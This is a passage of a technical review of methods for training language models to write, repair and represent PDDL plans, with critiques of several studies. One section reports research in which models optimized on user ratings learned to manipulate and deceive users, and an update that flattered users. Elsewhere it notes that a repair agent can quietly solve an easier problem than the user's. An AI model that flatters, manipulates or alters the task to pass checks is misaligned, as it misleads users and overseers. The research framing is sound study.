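Their procedure also restarted every round from the original Qwen3 4B, so damage to the model could pass from one round to the next only through the training data. A developer who keeps training the latest model would have less protection. A model could also produce less varied plans or get worse at other tasks without solving fewer planning problems, and *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answer is right.

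Theory suggests that the long-term result depends on the verifier. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a loop in which a linear model generates data and a verifier accepts only the points that fit its own estimate of the truth. Filtering improves the model at first, but over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's estimate, including any error in it. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not what it converges to. In planning, the PDDL file corresponds to the verifier's estimate. If the result carries over, a long loop would produce plans that are valid according to the file, whether or not the file is right.

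Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove that a model repeatedly retrained only on preferred samples of its own output converges to its original distribution restricted to the highest-scoring outputs. If every valid plan scores the same, the model keeps producing valid plans in their original proportions, but if shorter plans score higher, it ends up producing only the shortest. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can match any distribution, so a model retrained on a few hundred examples would probably lose variety even without a preference for short plans.

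### Training a model to choose repairs

Accepted runs can also train a model that does not write plans. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, a system built on La Malfa and colleagues' planning framework. A language model translates a task from ordinary language into PDDL, Fast Downward searches for a plan, and VAL checks it. If this fails, the system picks one of 21 repair agents, such as one that fixes object types or reorders actions, and tries again. In the original framework, a large prompted model makes each choice, while HALO uses a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B that outputs only the agent's number, from 0 to 20.

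The training data came from GPT-5-mini, which made these choices on problems from 11 domains. Mangannavar and colleagues kept about 200 runs that ended in a valid plan and made about 5,000 variants of them by rewording the tasks and renaming objects. A language model then selected the best 2,000 or so. These supplied 12,000 to 15,000 training examples, each pairing the current state of the system with the agent that GPT-5-mini chose next. Three fixed rules handle the obvious choices, about 35% of the total.

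| Benchmark | GPT-5-mini chooses | Gemini 3 Flash chooses | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Natural Plan (trips, meetings and calendars) | 51.5% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Classical planning | 93.0% | 93.0% (some domains only) | 95.8% |

When Mangannavar and colleagues left four of the domains out of training, HALO's success rate in those four stayed within about 5 to 8 points of its rate in the training domains. Models trained to write plans almost always fail in new domains. The difference makes sense, because a syntax or type error needs much the same repair in any domain, and Fast Downward does the planning. HALO therefore does not make a language model a better planner, and it still needs a planner, a verifier and other language models at run time. It also learned from a stronger model's runs in a single round, so its training is closer to imitating a teacher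 than to Corrêa and colleagues' loop.

HALO did better than its teacher on all three benchmarks. Mangannavar and colleagues credit the fixed rules and the filter, which removed the teacher's failed runs. They call the filter essential but report no experiment without it, so how much it contributed is unknown. The filter treats every choice in a successful run as correct, including useless ones that a later repair made up for.

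Two of the measurements favour HALO. The first counts a run as successful if the plan is valid under the PDDL that the system itself wrote. One repair agent adds missing facts to the starting state so that the planner can find a solution, and if an added fact is wrong, the system has solved an easier problem than the user's. This affects all three columns, but it also means that HALO may have learned to make such changes. The second, a reported 45-fold reduction in cost, compares HALO's local computation alone with a GPT-5-mini figure that includes the repair agents' calls to language models. HALO still needs those calls, though fewer.

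### User selection as a hidden reward

Corrêa and colleagues also worry about loops that nobody designs. Chatbot users tend to share the answers they like, and developers later train the next model on web text that includes those answers. The users' choices then work like a reward function that nobody has written down or inspected. This reward could conflict with safety training, and a bias among the users who choose what to share could grow with each generation.

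The experiment supports the first part of this argument, because selection alone changed the model substantially, with no explicit reward and only a few hundred examples. It does not test the rest. VAL took the place of the users, so the selection rule was known, consistent and exactly what the researchers wanted. They did not measure any safety-related behaviour. Their training data also contained only selected outputs, whereas on the web such outputs are mixed with much other text.

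The shortest-plan rule is a small test of whether a hidden preference affects later models, and the effect was weak. Five rounds of favouring short plans did not make later models' plans for the same problem clearly shorter. This may be because a preference can influence the next model only when there are alternatives to choose from, and there were few. The first five passes in Blocksworld produced about 584 valid plans for 356 problems, or 1.6 per problem.

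In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, a model is trained on outputs that users pick. A user sees several outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is how much the user likes it. If the user chooses among very many outputs, each round of training multiplies an output's probability by e^r and then rescales the total to 1. If users like one answer one unit more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 per round, or 148 over five rounds. With only four outputs to choose from, no output's probability can grow more than fourfold in a round. Mixing in enough outside data keeps the model near its starting point, though users' preferences still have some effect.

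These results come from mathematics and from experiments on toy data and small images. In later studies of the same kind, the outcome depends on the details. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data does not protect an image model from malicious selection. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when two models train on each other's outputs, more human selection can make a model fit its users' preferences less well.

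Language models provide better evidence that user approval can be a harmful reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), repeated training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings led models to manipulate users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered users and reinforced their negative emotions, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update included a new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI says that this and other changes together probably weakened its main reward signal (quoted by Simon Willison, 2025).

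In both cases, though, the developers put the ratings into training on purpose. Corrêa and colleagues are concerned about selection that nobody intends as training, and none of these studies tests that in a language model and then measures safety. Their planning loop could provide a first test. A researcher could replace VAL with a judge that prefers plans that skip a safety step, mix the selected plans with other training data, and count how often the step is missing after each round.

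## Experiments with corrected and explained failures

Training only on accepted plans discards every plan that VAL rejects. Most steps in a rejected plan are often sound, and the plan shows what the model gets wrong. A developer can correct the plan and train on the corrected version, or train the model to explain why the plan fails. Models trained in these ways plan better, but the experiments do not yet show that training on a corrected plan improves a model more than training on an accepted one.

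### Three repairs of one plan

Take the three-block problem again, with C on A and the goal of putting A on B. Suppose the model writes this plan:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Stack C on B.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.

VAL reports that step 4 fails because B is not clear, but the mistake is step 2, which puts C on the one block that has to stay clear. The shortest remaining solution takes four actions at the start, three after step 1, four after step 2 and five after step 3, so step 2 is the first step that lengthens it.

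A developer can repair the plan in three ways:

| Repair | Resulting plan | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Replan from the failure | Unstack C from A, stack C on B, pick up A, put down A, unstack C from B, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | 8 |
| Change step 2 | Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | 4 |
| Discard the attempt and plan afresh | Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | 4 |

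The eight-step plan teaches the model to recover, provided that the developer leaves the first three actions, including the mistake, out of the loss.

Changing step 2 teaches the model to put C on the table at the point where it went wrong. Planning from scratch gives the same four actions, so training on either has the same effect here. In longer problems the two repairs usually differ. A planner that starts from scratch may build the towers in another order, which changes nearly every action the model wrote. A local change keeps the target close to the model's own plan, which should make it easier to learn, but it also keeps any unnecessary actions in the rest of the plan.

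This assumes that the training prompt contains only the problem. If the prompt also contains the failed plan and VAL's report, the model learns to repair plans, which is a different skill from writing them.

However a plan is repaired, the developer has to check it again. VAL's report on the plan above amounts to "make B clear", but the obvious fix, inserting "unstack C from B" before step 4, fails because the hand is already holding A. Changing an early step also changes every state after it, so later actions that used to work may fail.

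In one published training example, Verma and colleagues give the model a failing plan for a problem with three blocks on the table, where the goal is A on B and B on C. The target response explains the failure correctly but then recommends an impossible "correct sequence": pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. The model can't pick up B in the third step because A is on top of it. Running VAL on the recommendation would have caught the error before the model trained on it.

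### Earlier work on reasoning mistakes

Researchers first tried training on corrected mistakes in maths and general reasoning. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected faulty solutions from several language models. GPT-4 found the mistaken step in each one, explained it and wrote a corrected solution. Adding these corrections to ordinary worked solutions improved the fine-tuned models across several reasoning tasks. *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (2024) also reports gains from tuning models on both correct and incorrect reasoning.

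Both studies trained models on reasoning in ordinary language, which has no equivalent of VAL. Planning researchers have an advantage because VAL can check every action of a corrected plan. Training on corrections has also spread to agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. Verma and colleagues cite *AgentRefine* (2025), which tunes agents on refinement to help them generalise, among the studies in which fine-tuning helps planning.

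### PDDL-Instruct

Verma and colleagues' PDDL-Instruct is the best-known attempt to teach planning through explained failures. They applied it to Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 in two phases.

In the first phase, each example contains the PDDL files and a plan. For each action in turn, the target response lists the preconditions, whether they hold, the effects and the resulting state. Some plans are valid, while others contain a deliberate error, such as an unmet precondition, a wrongly applied effect, a fact that changes although no action affects it, or a failure to reach the goal.

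The published prompts for these examples include the plan in the input, so the model learns to judge an invalid plan without learning to write it. But the formula for the training loss, −log P(plan, explanation | domain, problem), makes the plan part of the target. Taken literally, this would make the model more likely to write invalid plans, followed by an explanation of what is wrong with them. Anyone repeating the experiment could avoid this by leaving the tokens of invalid plans out of the loss.

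In the second phase, the model writes its own plans as a chain of states and actions, and VAL checks each step. Two updates follow. The loss for the first one compares the state s that the model wrote after an action with the correct state s*:

L_step = |s △ s*| + 0.1 × penalty.

The term |s △ s*| counts the facts that appear in only one of the two states. If the model unstacks C from A but forgets that A is now clear and still lists the hand as empty, the count is 2. The penalty is 0 for a valid action, 1 for an unmet precondition or a wrong effect, and 1.5 for a missed goal. The second update looks at the whole plan:

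L_plan = 2 × [plan is invalid] + 0.5 × BCE(v, v̂).

The bracket is 1 for an invalid plan and 0 for a valid one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures how far v̂, the model's estimate of whether the plan is valid, is from VAL's verdict v. The cycle of planning, checking and updating runs up to 10 or 15 times.

Fine-tuning needs a loss that changes smoothly with the model's weights, but the penalties in these formulas count wrong facts in a finished text. They are constant for any given output, so their gradient is zero. As written, only the cross-entropy term can change the weights, and it trains the model to predict VAL's verdict rather than to write better plans. Verma and colleagues may have used the other terms as rewards, or trained on the correct states as targets, but the paper does not specify either. It also does not explain how they applied these losses to GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI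 has not released.

The role of corrected plans is also unclear. The second-phase prompts contain the model's failed plan, VAL's report and a request for a corrected version, but the published algorithm has no step that uses this version as a training target. PDDL-Instruct is therefore better evidence about explained failures than about corrected ones.

At test time the model wrote out its states and actions in a single pass, and VAL only marked the result. The table shows the valid plan rate of Llama-3 on 100 new problems per domain, with up to 15 training cycles in the second phase. The middle column is Blocksworld with misleading names in place of the usual ones:

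| Training | Blocksworld | Renamed Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Second phase only, detailed feedback | 72% | 17% | 45% |
| Both phases, binary feedback | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both phases, detailed feedback | 94% | 64% | 79% |

GPT-4 improved by similar amounts, from 35% to 91%, 3% to 59% and 6% to 78%. These gains are too large to be chance, and each phase adds something that the other does not. On Logistics, for example, the second phase adds 56 points to the first. Part of this may simply be because a model that goes through both phases is trained on more examples than a model that goes through one.

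The ablations also don't include a model trained only on explained valid plans, so the results don't show what the invalid plans contributed. They don't show the effect of writing out each state either, and that alone might account for much of the improvement.

Verma and colleagues tested how much detail the feedback should contain. Detailed feedback gave better results in all twelve comparisons across the two models, three domains and two cycle limits, by 5 to 15 points. With 100 problems per domain, a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the consistency of the results makes a real advantage likely.

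The name "binary feedback" is misleading, because the published prompt marks each step as valid or invalid and includes VAL's log, which identifies the action that failed. The detailed version adds an explanation of every step and advice that supplies the missing fact, such as "set (holding a) to true". The experiment therefore shows the value of explaining a failure when the prompt already identifies the failed action. Feedback consisting only of the word "invalid" might work much worse than either version.

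In renamed Blocksworld, 36% of the plans still failed. Wrongly applied effects were the largest category, at about a third of the failures. The model evidently has more trouble tracking state when the names don't indicate what an action changes.

### Were the test domains new?

The experiment by Verma and colleagues does not support their conclusion that the method generalises across domains. They write that they test the model on "new, unseen planning domains and problems", but they use only three domains, all from PlanBench, and report no result for a domain that was absent from training. The published training prompts are all for Blocksworld.

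If the training data covered all three domains, the results show that the model can solve new problems in familiar domains, as many fine-tuned models can. If the model trained only on Blocksworld, its 79% on Logistics would be extraordinary transfer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, Llama-3-8B, on Blocksworld plans, and it solved no Logistics problems. Verma and colleagues would surely have presented a reversal of that result as their main finding, so it is much more likely that their training data covered all three domains.

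Renamed Blocksworld has the same rules and solutions as Blocksworld, so it is not a new domain in the relevant sense either. Good results there show that the model relies less on familiar words, but not that it can learn a different set of rules.

PDDL-Instruct has not been tested by training on two of the domains and testing on the third. Mangannavar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on HALO, their model for choosing repair agents, and its performance dropped most in the renamed versions of Blocksworld and Logistics. Until PDDL-Instruct passes a similar test, the best guess for its performance in a new domain is zero, which is what Belcamino and colleagues measured for their model. Their model was smaller and did not write out its states, but Huang and colleagues' model wrote out preconditions and effects and also produced no valid plans in unseen domains.

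### Corrections kept in the prompt

Corrections can also help without training. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, by Aditya Kumar and William Cohen, describes localized in-context learning (L-ICL), which collects corrections on training problems and keeps them in the prompt.

The prompt describes a set of small routines, such as one that lists the possible moves from a position, but doesn't include their code. The model has to write out what each routine would return as it plans. A simulator then replays the plan up to the first impossible action, and a symbolic program works out what the routine should have returned there. For example, if the plan runs into a wall at position (3, 4) of a maze, a new line in the prompt shows that the possible moves from there are north and south.

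In mazes and Sokoban, L-ICL can also correct the first legal move that departs from the shortest route. In Blocksworld it corrects only impossible actions, so in the failed three-block plan above it would correct the last step and not step 2. That correction would show the model that nothing can go on B while C is there, but not that C should have gone on the table.

Kumar and Cohen call a plan valid when it is only executable. The table gives their results for DeepSeek V3 after corrections from 60 training problems, with 100 test problems per task:

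| Task | Executable, best other method | Executable, L-ICL format without corrections | Executable, with corrections | Reaches the goal, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 8 × 8 grid | 59% | 40% | 89% | 89% |
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 7% | 20% | 40% | 21% |
| Sokoban layout without boxes | 25% | 21% | 63% | 49% |
| Sokoban, one box | 36% | 19% | 46% | 20% |
| Blocksworld, five blocks | 51% | 50% | 68% | 66% |

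On the two-room grid, the best method other than L-ICL was a majority vote over five plans. Putting whole solved problems in the prompt did far worse. With 20,000 characters of them, only 21% of plans were executable, while L-ICL's corrections took up about 2,000 characters. A complete solution shows a route that works but not which moves the walls block, and most of it covers steps the model would have got right anyway.

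The corrections helped less with reaching the goal. In Sokoban with one box, fewer than half of the executable plans reached it. A correction at a single step can teach the model a rule, but it cannot easily teach the model to look several moves ahead.

Kumar and Cohen also tested the effect of wrong corrections by randomly altering some of them, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner in the 10 × 10 maze. The share of executable plans was 57% when all the corrections were correct, and fell to 51%, 47% and 36% when 10%, 20% and 50% of them were altered. When the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the corrections, the share was 35%, so its corrections were about as useful as the set in which half were altered. A program had already found the failing step for Sonnet, an advantage that a developer without a simulator would lack.

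These results do not show that bad corrections are harmless. The test did not include a run of Haiku in the same format without corrections, so it is unclear how much the corrupted set contributed to the 36%. A plain request to reason step by step, also without corrections, gave 26%.

In another test, Kumar and Cohen replaced the corrections with correct examples from randomly chosen positions, which comes close to comparing corrected failures with ordinary correct examples. When the prompt included a map of the maze, 59% of plans were executable with corrections and 52% with random examples, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the map, the figures were 32% and 8%. Choosing examples where the model fails therefore seems to matter most when the model has no other way to find the rule.

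For one domain and a capable model, a developer may gain little by training these corrections into the weights. L-ICL's prompt is short, and the model answers in one call without a verifier at run time. A developer can also read the corrections and delete a bad one, which is impossible after fine-tuning. The corrections carry over to harder problems of the same kind. With 120 training problems from 10 × 10 mazes, success on 15 × 15 mazes rose from 9% to 49%.

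Fine-tuning still has its usual advantages over long prompts, especially for small models, and it would let one model serve many domains. The model could also learn something more general than it would from a list of examples. Kumar and Cohen did not fine-tune a model on their corrections, so their results cannot show whether any of these benefits justifies the training.

### Training a model to make repairs

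Some researchers train models to repair plans, with the failed plan and a report of the failure in the prompt. Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *World State Generator*. They built synthetic worlds in which a program enforces the rules, covering seven areas that include physical tasks, web search and office software. Three open language models with around 30 billion parameters worked through tasks in these worlds. The models' plans listed conditions to bring about, such as "the invoice has been approved", rather than actions.

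When a condition could not be reached, the model received a report of what had happened instead and rewrote the rest of the plan. For instance, if the software rejected a submission because the invoice was still a draft, a good repair put the approval before the submission. Jeong and colleagues kept 238,563 (31%) of the 775,180 attempted repairs.

Their rule for keeping a repair is weaker than checking a corrected plan with VAL. It required at least one condition in the new plan to come true but did not require the run to reach the goal, and about half of the kept runs did not reach it. In most of the worlds, a language model decided whether an intermediate condition held. They also removed repairs that repeated a failed plan.

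Fine-tuning on these repairs raised the scores of two models on all seven public benchmarks, by 3.4 to 31.9 points, although none of the training data came from those benchmarks. The trained models also wasted fewer attempts. On REAL, a set of simulated websites, 38% of Gemma4-31B's repairs merely reworded the failed condition before training, compared with 19% afterward. Each model gained least on the benchmark with PDDL problems, where one model's success rate rose from 53.3% to 58.3% and the other's from 58.3% to 61.7%.

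This is much better transfer than fine-tuned plan writers achieve, probably because repair is easier to transfer. The failure report identifies the rule the model broke, so the model does not have to know the rule in advance. However, the result provides little evidence about zero-shot planning, because the untrained model wrote every first plan and the trained model took over only after a failure.

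Training on repairs can make a model's first plans worse. In *Plan-and-Patch*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models for household tasks and a crafting game. One writes text from left to right in the usual way, and the other is a diffusion model, which fills in many positions at once. The training data included real failures and valid plans that the researchers had damaged on purpose. Only the corrected part of a plan counted towards the loss, so the models did not learn to reproduce the mistakes.

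When they trained a model on whole plans and then on repairs, its repairs hardly improved and its whole plans got much worse, mostly because it lost the required format. Training on both kinds of example together solved this, and all 234 plans that each final model wrote for the test tasks had the right format. By contrast, when Jeong and colleagues mixed first plans into their repair data, the model overfitted faster and lost some of the planning ability it had before training, so they trained on repairs alone.

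The two findings are compatible. Kumar and colleagues needed a special plan format that the original models had not been trained on, so training had to keep reinforcing it. Jeong and colleagues started from larger models that could already write a usable first plan from a prompt, and extra training on first plans could only make that ability worse. A higher learning rate or a larger LoRA adapter caused the same damage. In either case, a developer who trains on repairs should measure the quality of first plans separately.

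*Plan-and-Patch* also measures how much the difficulty of finding the real mistake affects repairs. The researchers had each model repair 175 failed plans twice, once with the part to replace chosen by a language model that had access to a correct plan, and once with the choice based only on the record of what had happened. Without the correct plan, the share of successful repairs fell by 12 percentage points for the diffusion model and 8.6 for the ordinary one.

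Kumar and colleagues show that one model can learn both to plan and to repair plans. They do not report how the jointly trained models compare with models trained on whole plans alone, so their results do not show whether learning to repair improves a model's first plans.

### Repairing the problem description

A planning system can also fail because its PDDL is wrong. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates a plain-language description into a PDDL problem file, and Fast Downward finds the plan. The model never writes a plan, but its training uses failures in a way that would also work for plans.

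After SFT on correct files, Jiang and colleagues trained the model on preference pairs. Each pair has a correct file y⁺ and a damaged copy y⁻, which a program makes by altering the original. They kept a damaged copy only if the planner could not solve it, or solved it with a much worse plan. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

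where x is the description, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, β sets the strength of the preference and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the correct file becomes twice as likely and the damaged one half as likely, the loss with β = 1 falls to 0.22.

DPO thus directly lowers the probability of a failure, which SFT on accepted plans never does. However, its loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even while the correct file becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the damaged file falls faster. Damaged copies may also differ from the mistakes the model actually makes.

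At run time, the system sends errors from the parser or planner back to the model for up to five rounds of repair. The table shows how often Fast Downward could solve the resulting file, among files with correct syntax:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | With repair at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
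| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the first three models. For Llama, repair may have added nothing, because the share of files with correct syntax fell slightly at the same time. GPT-OSS-20B got worse with fine-tuning, and repair only brought it back to where it started. The paper reports no run that adds or removes only the preference pairs, so their effect is unknown.

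A solvable file can still describe the wrong problem. This can happen when HALO's repair agent adds missing facts. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model leaves out a road between two places in a delivery task, then adds it because the planner finds no solution. The addition is correct only if the user mentioned the road. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) found that files for problems with numerical quantities seldom matched the intended problem exactly, even with such checks and a critic's feedback. A corrected file therefore needs to be compared with the user's request as well as run through a planner.

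### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares corrected plans with plans accepted without correction, using the same amount of training data. An and colleagues report that corrections and ordinary solutions differ in effectiveness as training data for reasoning tasks, and Kumar and Cohen test a similar question by using random examples in the prompt. Neither result shows what happens when a model trains on whole plans.

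A fair experiment would start with one model and let it attempt a large set of problems once. The developer would then build three training sets of equal size:

| Training set | Problems | Target plans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Those the model solved | The model's own valid plans |
| Corrected | Those the model failed | The model's own plans, repaired and checked again |
| Fresh | The same failed problems | New plans from a symbolic planner |

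If a model trained on corrected plans did better than one trained on accepted plans, the reason could be the harder problems that the corrected plans come from rather than the corrections. The fresh plans remove this ambiguity because they solve the same problems as the corrected ones. Every prompt should contain only the problem, so that each model learns to plan rather than to repair plans.

The training sets should match in number of tokens as well as examples, because repaired plans are often longer. Each training run should be repeated with several random seeds, because Belcamino and colleagues' Blocksworld scores were so unstable. The test set also has to be larger than usual. If the models solve about 80% of the problems, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference requires roughly 1,000 test problems per model. With 100 problems, the difference would have to be about 16 points.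 Some test problems should come from a domain that none of the training sets includes.

A fourth set could add an explanation of the original failure to each corrected plan, which would test the central idea of PDDL-Instruct. If the corrected and fresh plans work equally well, a developer with a planner can skip the repairs and use it to generate new plans for the problems the model failed.

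## Probes of what fine-tuned planners represent

The experiments described so far evaluate a model by the plans it writes. A valid plan can come from a model that tracks where the blocks are, or from one that reproduces word sequences common in its training plans. The difference matters when problems no longer resemble the training data, so some researchers look inside the model for evidence of which it is doing. Their results suggest that fine-tuned planners represent at least part of the state of the world, but that this is not enough for good planning.

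### Linear probes and action rankings

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that reads one fact from this list, such as whether an action is possible. It computes

P(possible) = σ(w · h),

where h is the hidden state, w is an equally long list of weights, w · h is the sum of their pairwise products, and σ, the function used in the DPO loss, turns that sum into a probability. The researcher gets the right answers from the PDDL rules, fits w on some examples and tests it on others. The language model itself does not change. A classifier this simple can hardly work out the rules of Blocksworld by itself, so if it succeeds, the hidden state must already contain the information in an accessible form.

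In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) applied such probes to gemma2-9b-instruct, an open nine-billion-parameter Google model, after SFT on plans. They had the fine-tuned model write a plan for a new problem and cut the plan off at a random step. They then appended each conceivable next action in turn and recorded the hidden states and probabilities for that action's tokens.

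If the cut in the three-block problem comes after "unstack C from A", three of the 18 conceivable next actions are possible: putting C down, stacking it on A and stacking it on B. The probe has to separate these three from the other 15. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of actions labelled possible that are possible with the share of possible actions that the probe finds. In these experiments, impossible actions often made up over 90% of the total, so a probe that labelled every action impossible would be right most of the time but have an F1 of zero.

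The second measure uses the model's output probabilities. The model passes on a test plan only if every possible next action has a higher average log probability per token than every impossible one. This test is strict, since a random ordering of the 18 actions in the example would pass once in 816 attempts on average.

### Three kinds of training plan

Emami and colleagues compared three sources of plans:

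- **Optimal plans** came from Fast Downward. The name is loose, because the planner's heuristic search may not always find the shortest plan.
- **Random walks** came from a program that took a few possible actions at random and then declared the final state to be the goal.
- **Random walks without repeats** came from the same program with a ban on returning to any state already visited in that walk.

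Each model trained on about 21,900 Blocksworld plans with three to five blocks, or about 16,200 plans from a simplified Logistics domain with one plane and no trucks. Emami and colleagues call a plan valid when it is only executable, and they count separately how many plans reach the goal. On 166 held-out problems per domain, both figures were at least 97% for all three kinds of training. The probes also read action validity almost perfectly from the middle layers upwards. Only the ranking test separated the models:

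| Training plans | Correct rankings, Blocksworld | Correct rankings, Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without repeats | 36% | 33% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% |

The high scores for plans are weak evidence that the models follow the rules. The full set of Blocksworld random walks has 1,013 goal states, one for every possible arrangement of three, four or five blocks (587 with the hand empty and 426 with a block in it). So the random-walk models had trained on nearly every state that could occur in the test, and only the combination of start and goal was new.

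### Why the rankings differ from the probes

Emami and colleagues conclude that a model can have good internal representations of validity even when its output probabilities do not reflect them. The training loss explains much of this. After "unstack C from A", the optimal plan for the three-block problem always continues with "put down C". Stacking C back on A is possible but useless, so SFT pushes its probability toward zero along with those of the impossible actions. The ranking test then compares tiny probabilities that training did little to order. A model that imitates a planner successfully would therefore score low, so a low score does not show that the model fails to represent where the blocks are.

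The ban on repeated states has a similar effect. After a walk picks up A from the table, putting A straight back down is possible but never occurs in the training data. Emami and colleagues suggest that this caused the drop from 80% to 36%. The drop weakens their broader claim that training data with better coverage of the possible states gives a more accurate model of the world, because they introduced the ban to improve coverage and the rankings got worse.

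The probe also has an easier task than the ranking, because it reads the hidden state while the model is processing an action already in the text, whereas the ranking depends on the probability of each token before it appears. All the training plans were executable, so impossible actions are also unfamiliar, and the probe may partly detect unfamiliarity rather than impossibility. Emami and colleagues report no probe of gemma2 before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the information SFT added.

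In the random-walk models, probes for individual facts predicted perfectly whether the hand was empty, but did poorly on which block was on which. With five blocks, 20 of the 36 facts that describe a state are about whether one block is on another. Most of these 20 are false at any moment, and Emami and colleagues note that this imbalance may have lowered the scores.

The information may also be encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Unstacking C from A is possible only if C is on A, so a model that encodes the validity of that action must have some access to that fact. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found, for example, that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, non-linearly encoded a rough map of the grid it was moving through.

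### Larger problems reverse the order

Emami and colleagues then tested the Blocksworld models on 261 problems with 6 to 10 blocks. The table shows the share of plans that reached the goal, followed by the share that were executable:

| Blocks | Random walks | Random walks without repeats | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% / 72% | 53% / 53% | 59% / 64% |
| 7 | 0% / 60% | 28% / 30% | 31% / 40% |
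| 8 | 0% / 55% | 6% / 14% | 14% / 23% |
| 9 | 0% / 51% | 2% / 16% | 6% / 16% |
| 10 | 0% / 58% | 0% / 4% | 6% / 10% |

The models with the best rankings on small problems reached no goals on larger ones. Most of their plans were executable, so the models could still produce legal moves but not useful ones, much like the models in earlier experiments that failed in unseen domains. Training on random walks with repeats probably encourages this. A walk that picks up a block and puts it down again ends where it started, so its goal is close by and its plan contains wasted moves. A model trained on many such plans has few examples of how to reach a distant goal.

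Emami and colleagues describe the models trained without repeats as more robust, but the models trained on optimal plans reached more goals on average at every size. Their results varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points at six blocks compared with 5 for the models trained without repeats, so the difference between 53% and 59% could easily be chance.

Probes still decode action validity well on the larger problems, even in the models that never reached a goal. However, Emami and colleagues probed only executable plans. Leaving out the other plans hardly matters on small problems, but at ten blocks it removes about 90% of the plans from the models trained on optimal plans. The remaining plans are the ones in which the model was most likely to have tracked the state correctly. A better test would probe failed plans just before the first impossible action.

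### Choosing training plans

The ranking test is a poor guide for choosing training data when the aim is valid plans, because it measures whether a model gives probability to every legal move, while planning requires picking the few that lead to the goal. Optimal plans and random walks without repeats are both better training data than plain random walks. Walks without repeats are easier to generate than optimal plans because they require only a program that applies the action rules, not a planner.

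The best evidence for training on random walks comes from navigation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained transformers from scratch on taxi routes through Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of these models. In models trained on random walks, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections, compared with only 17.1% in models trained on slightly varied shortest paths.

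Beckmann and colleagues also repeatedly forced the taxi to make legal turns to which the model assigned low probability. The random-walk model still reached its destination in 63.1% of these tests, and the shortest-path model in 0.2%. This fits the earlier argument about drift into unfamiliar states, since shortest paths seldom visit the places where a taxi ends up after forced detours. The random-walk model also trained on almost three times as much text, which may account for some of its advantage.

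Random walks may teach a model what to do in unusual states, while planner-written plans teach it to make progress. Training on both might combine these benefits, but Emami and colleagues did not test a mixture.

More varied examples and mixed plan lengths also help models learn the action rules. *Internalized Experience* (Long, Dai et al., 2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to identify the possible actions in a state. Increasing the number of distinct source problems from 50 to 1,600, with the same number of training steps, improved accuracy in 12 of 13 planning domains, with a gain of 18 points in Blocksworld. Across nine domains, training on a mixture of two-, four- and six-action sequences, rather than only six-action ones, raised the share of completely correct answers from 42.9% to 67.8% while using slightly less text. These tests did not require whole plans, but the results support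 the earlier advice to mix problem sizes.

### Writing out intermediate states

If a model has trouble tracking the state, an obvious remedy is to train it to write the state down after each action. Emami and colleagues did this for all three kinds of training plan, with the full state after every action:

| Training plans | Goal reached, Blocksworld: actions only | With states | Goal reached, Logistics: actions only | With states |
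|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 75% | 100% | 5% |
| Random walks without repeats | 99% | 98% | 100% | 2% |
| Optimal plans | 100% | 92% | 99% | 98% |

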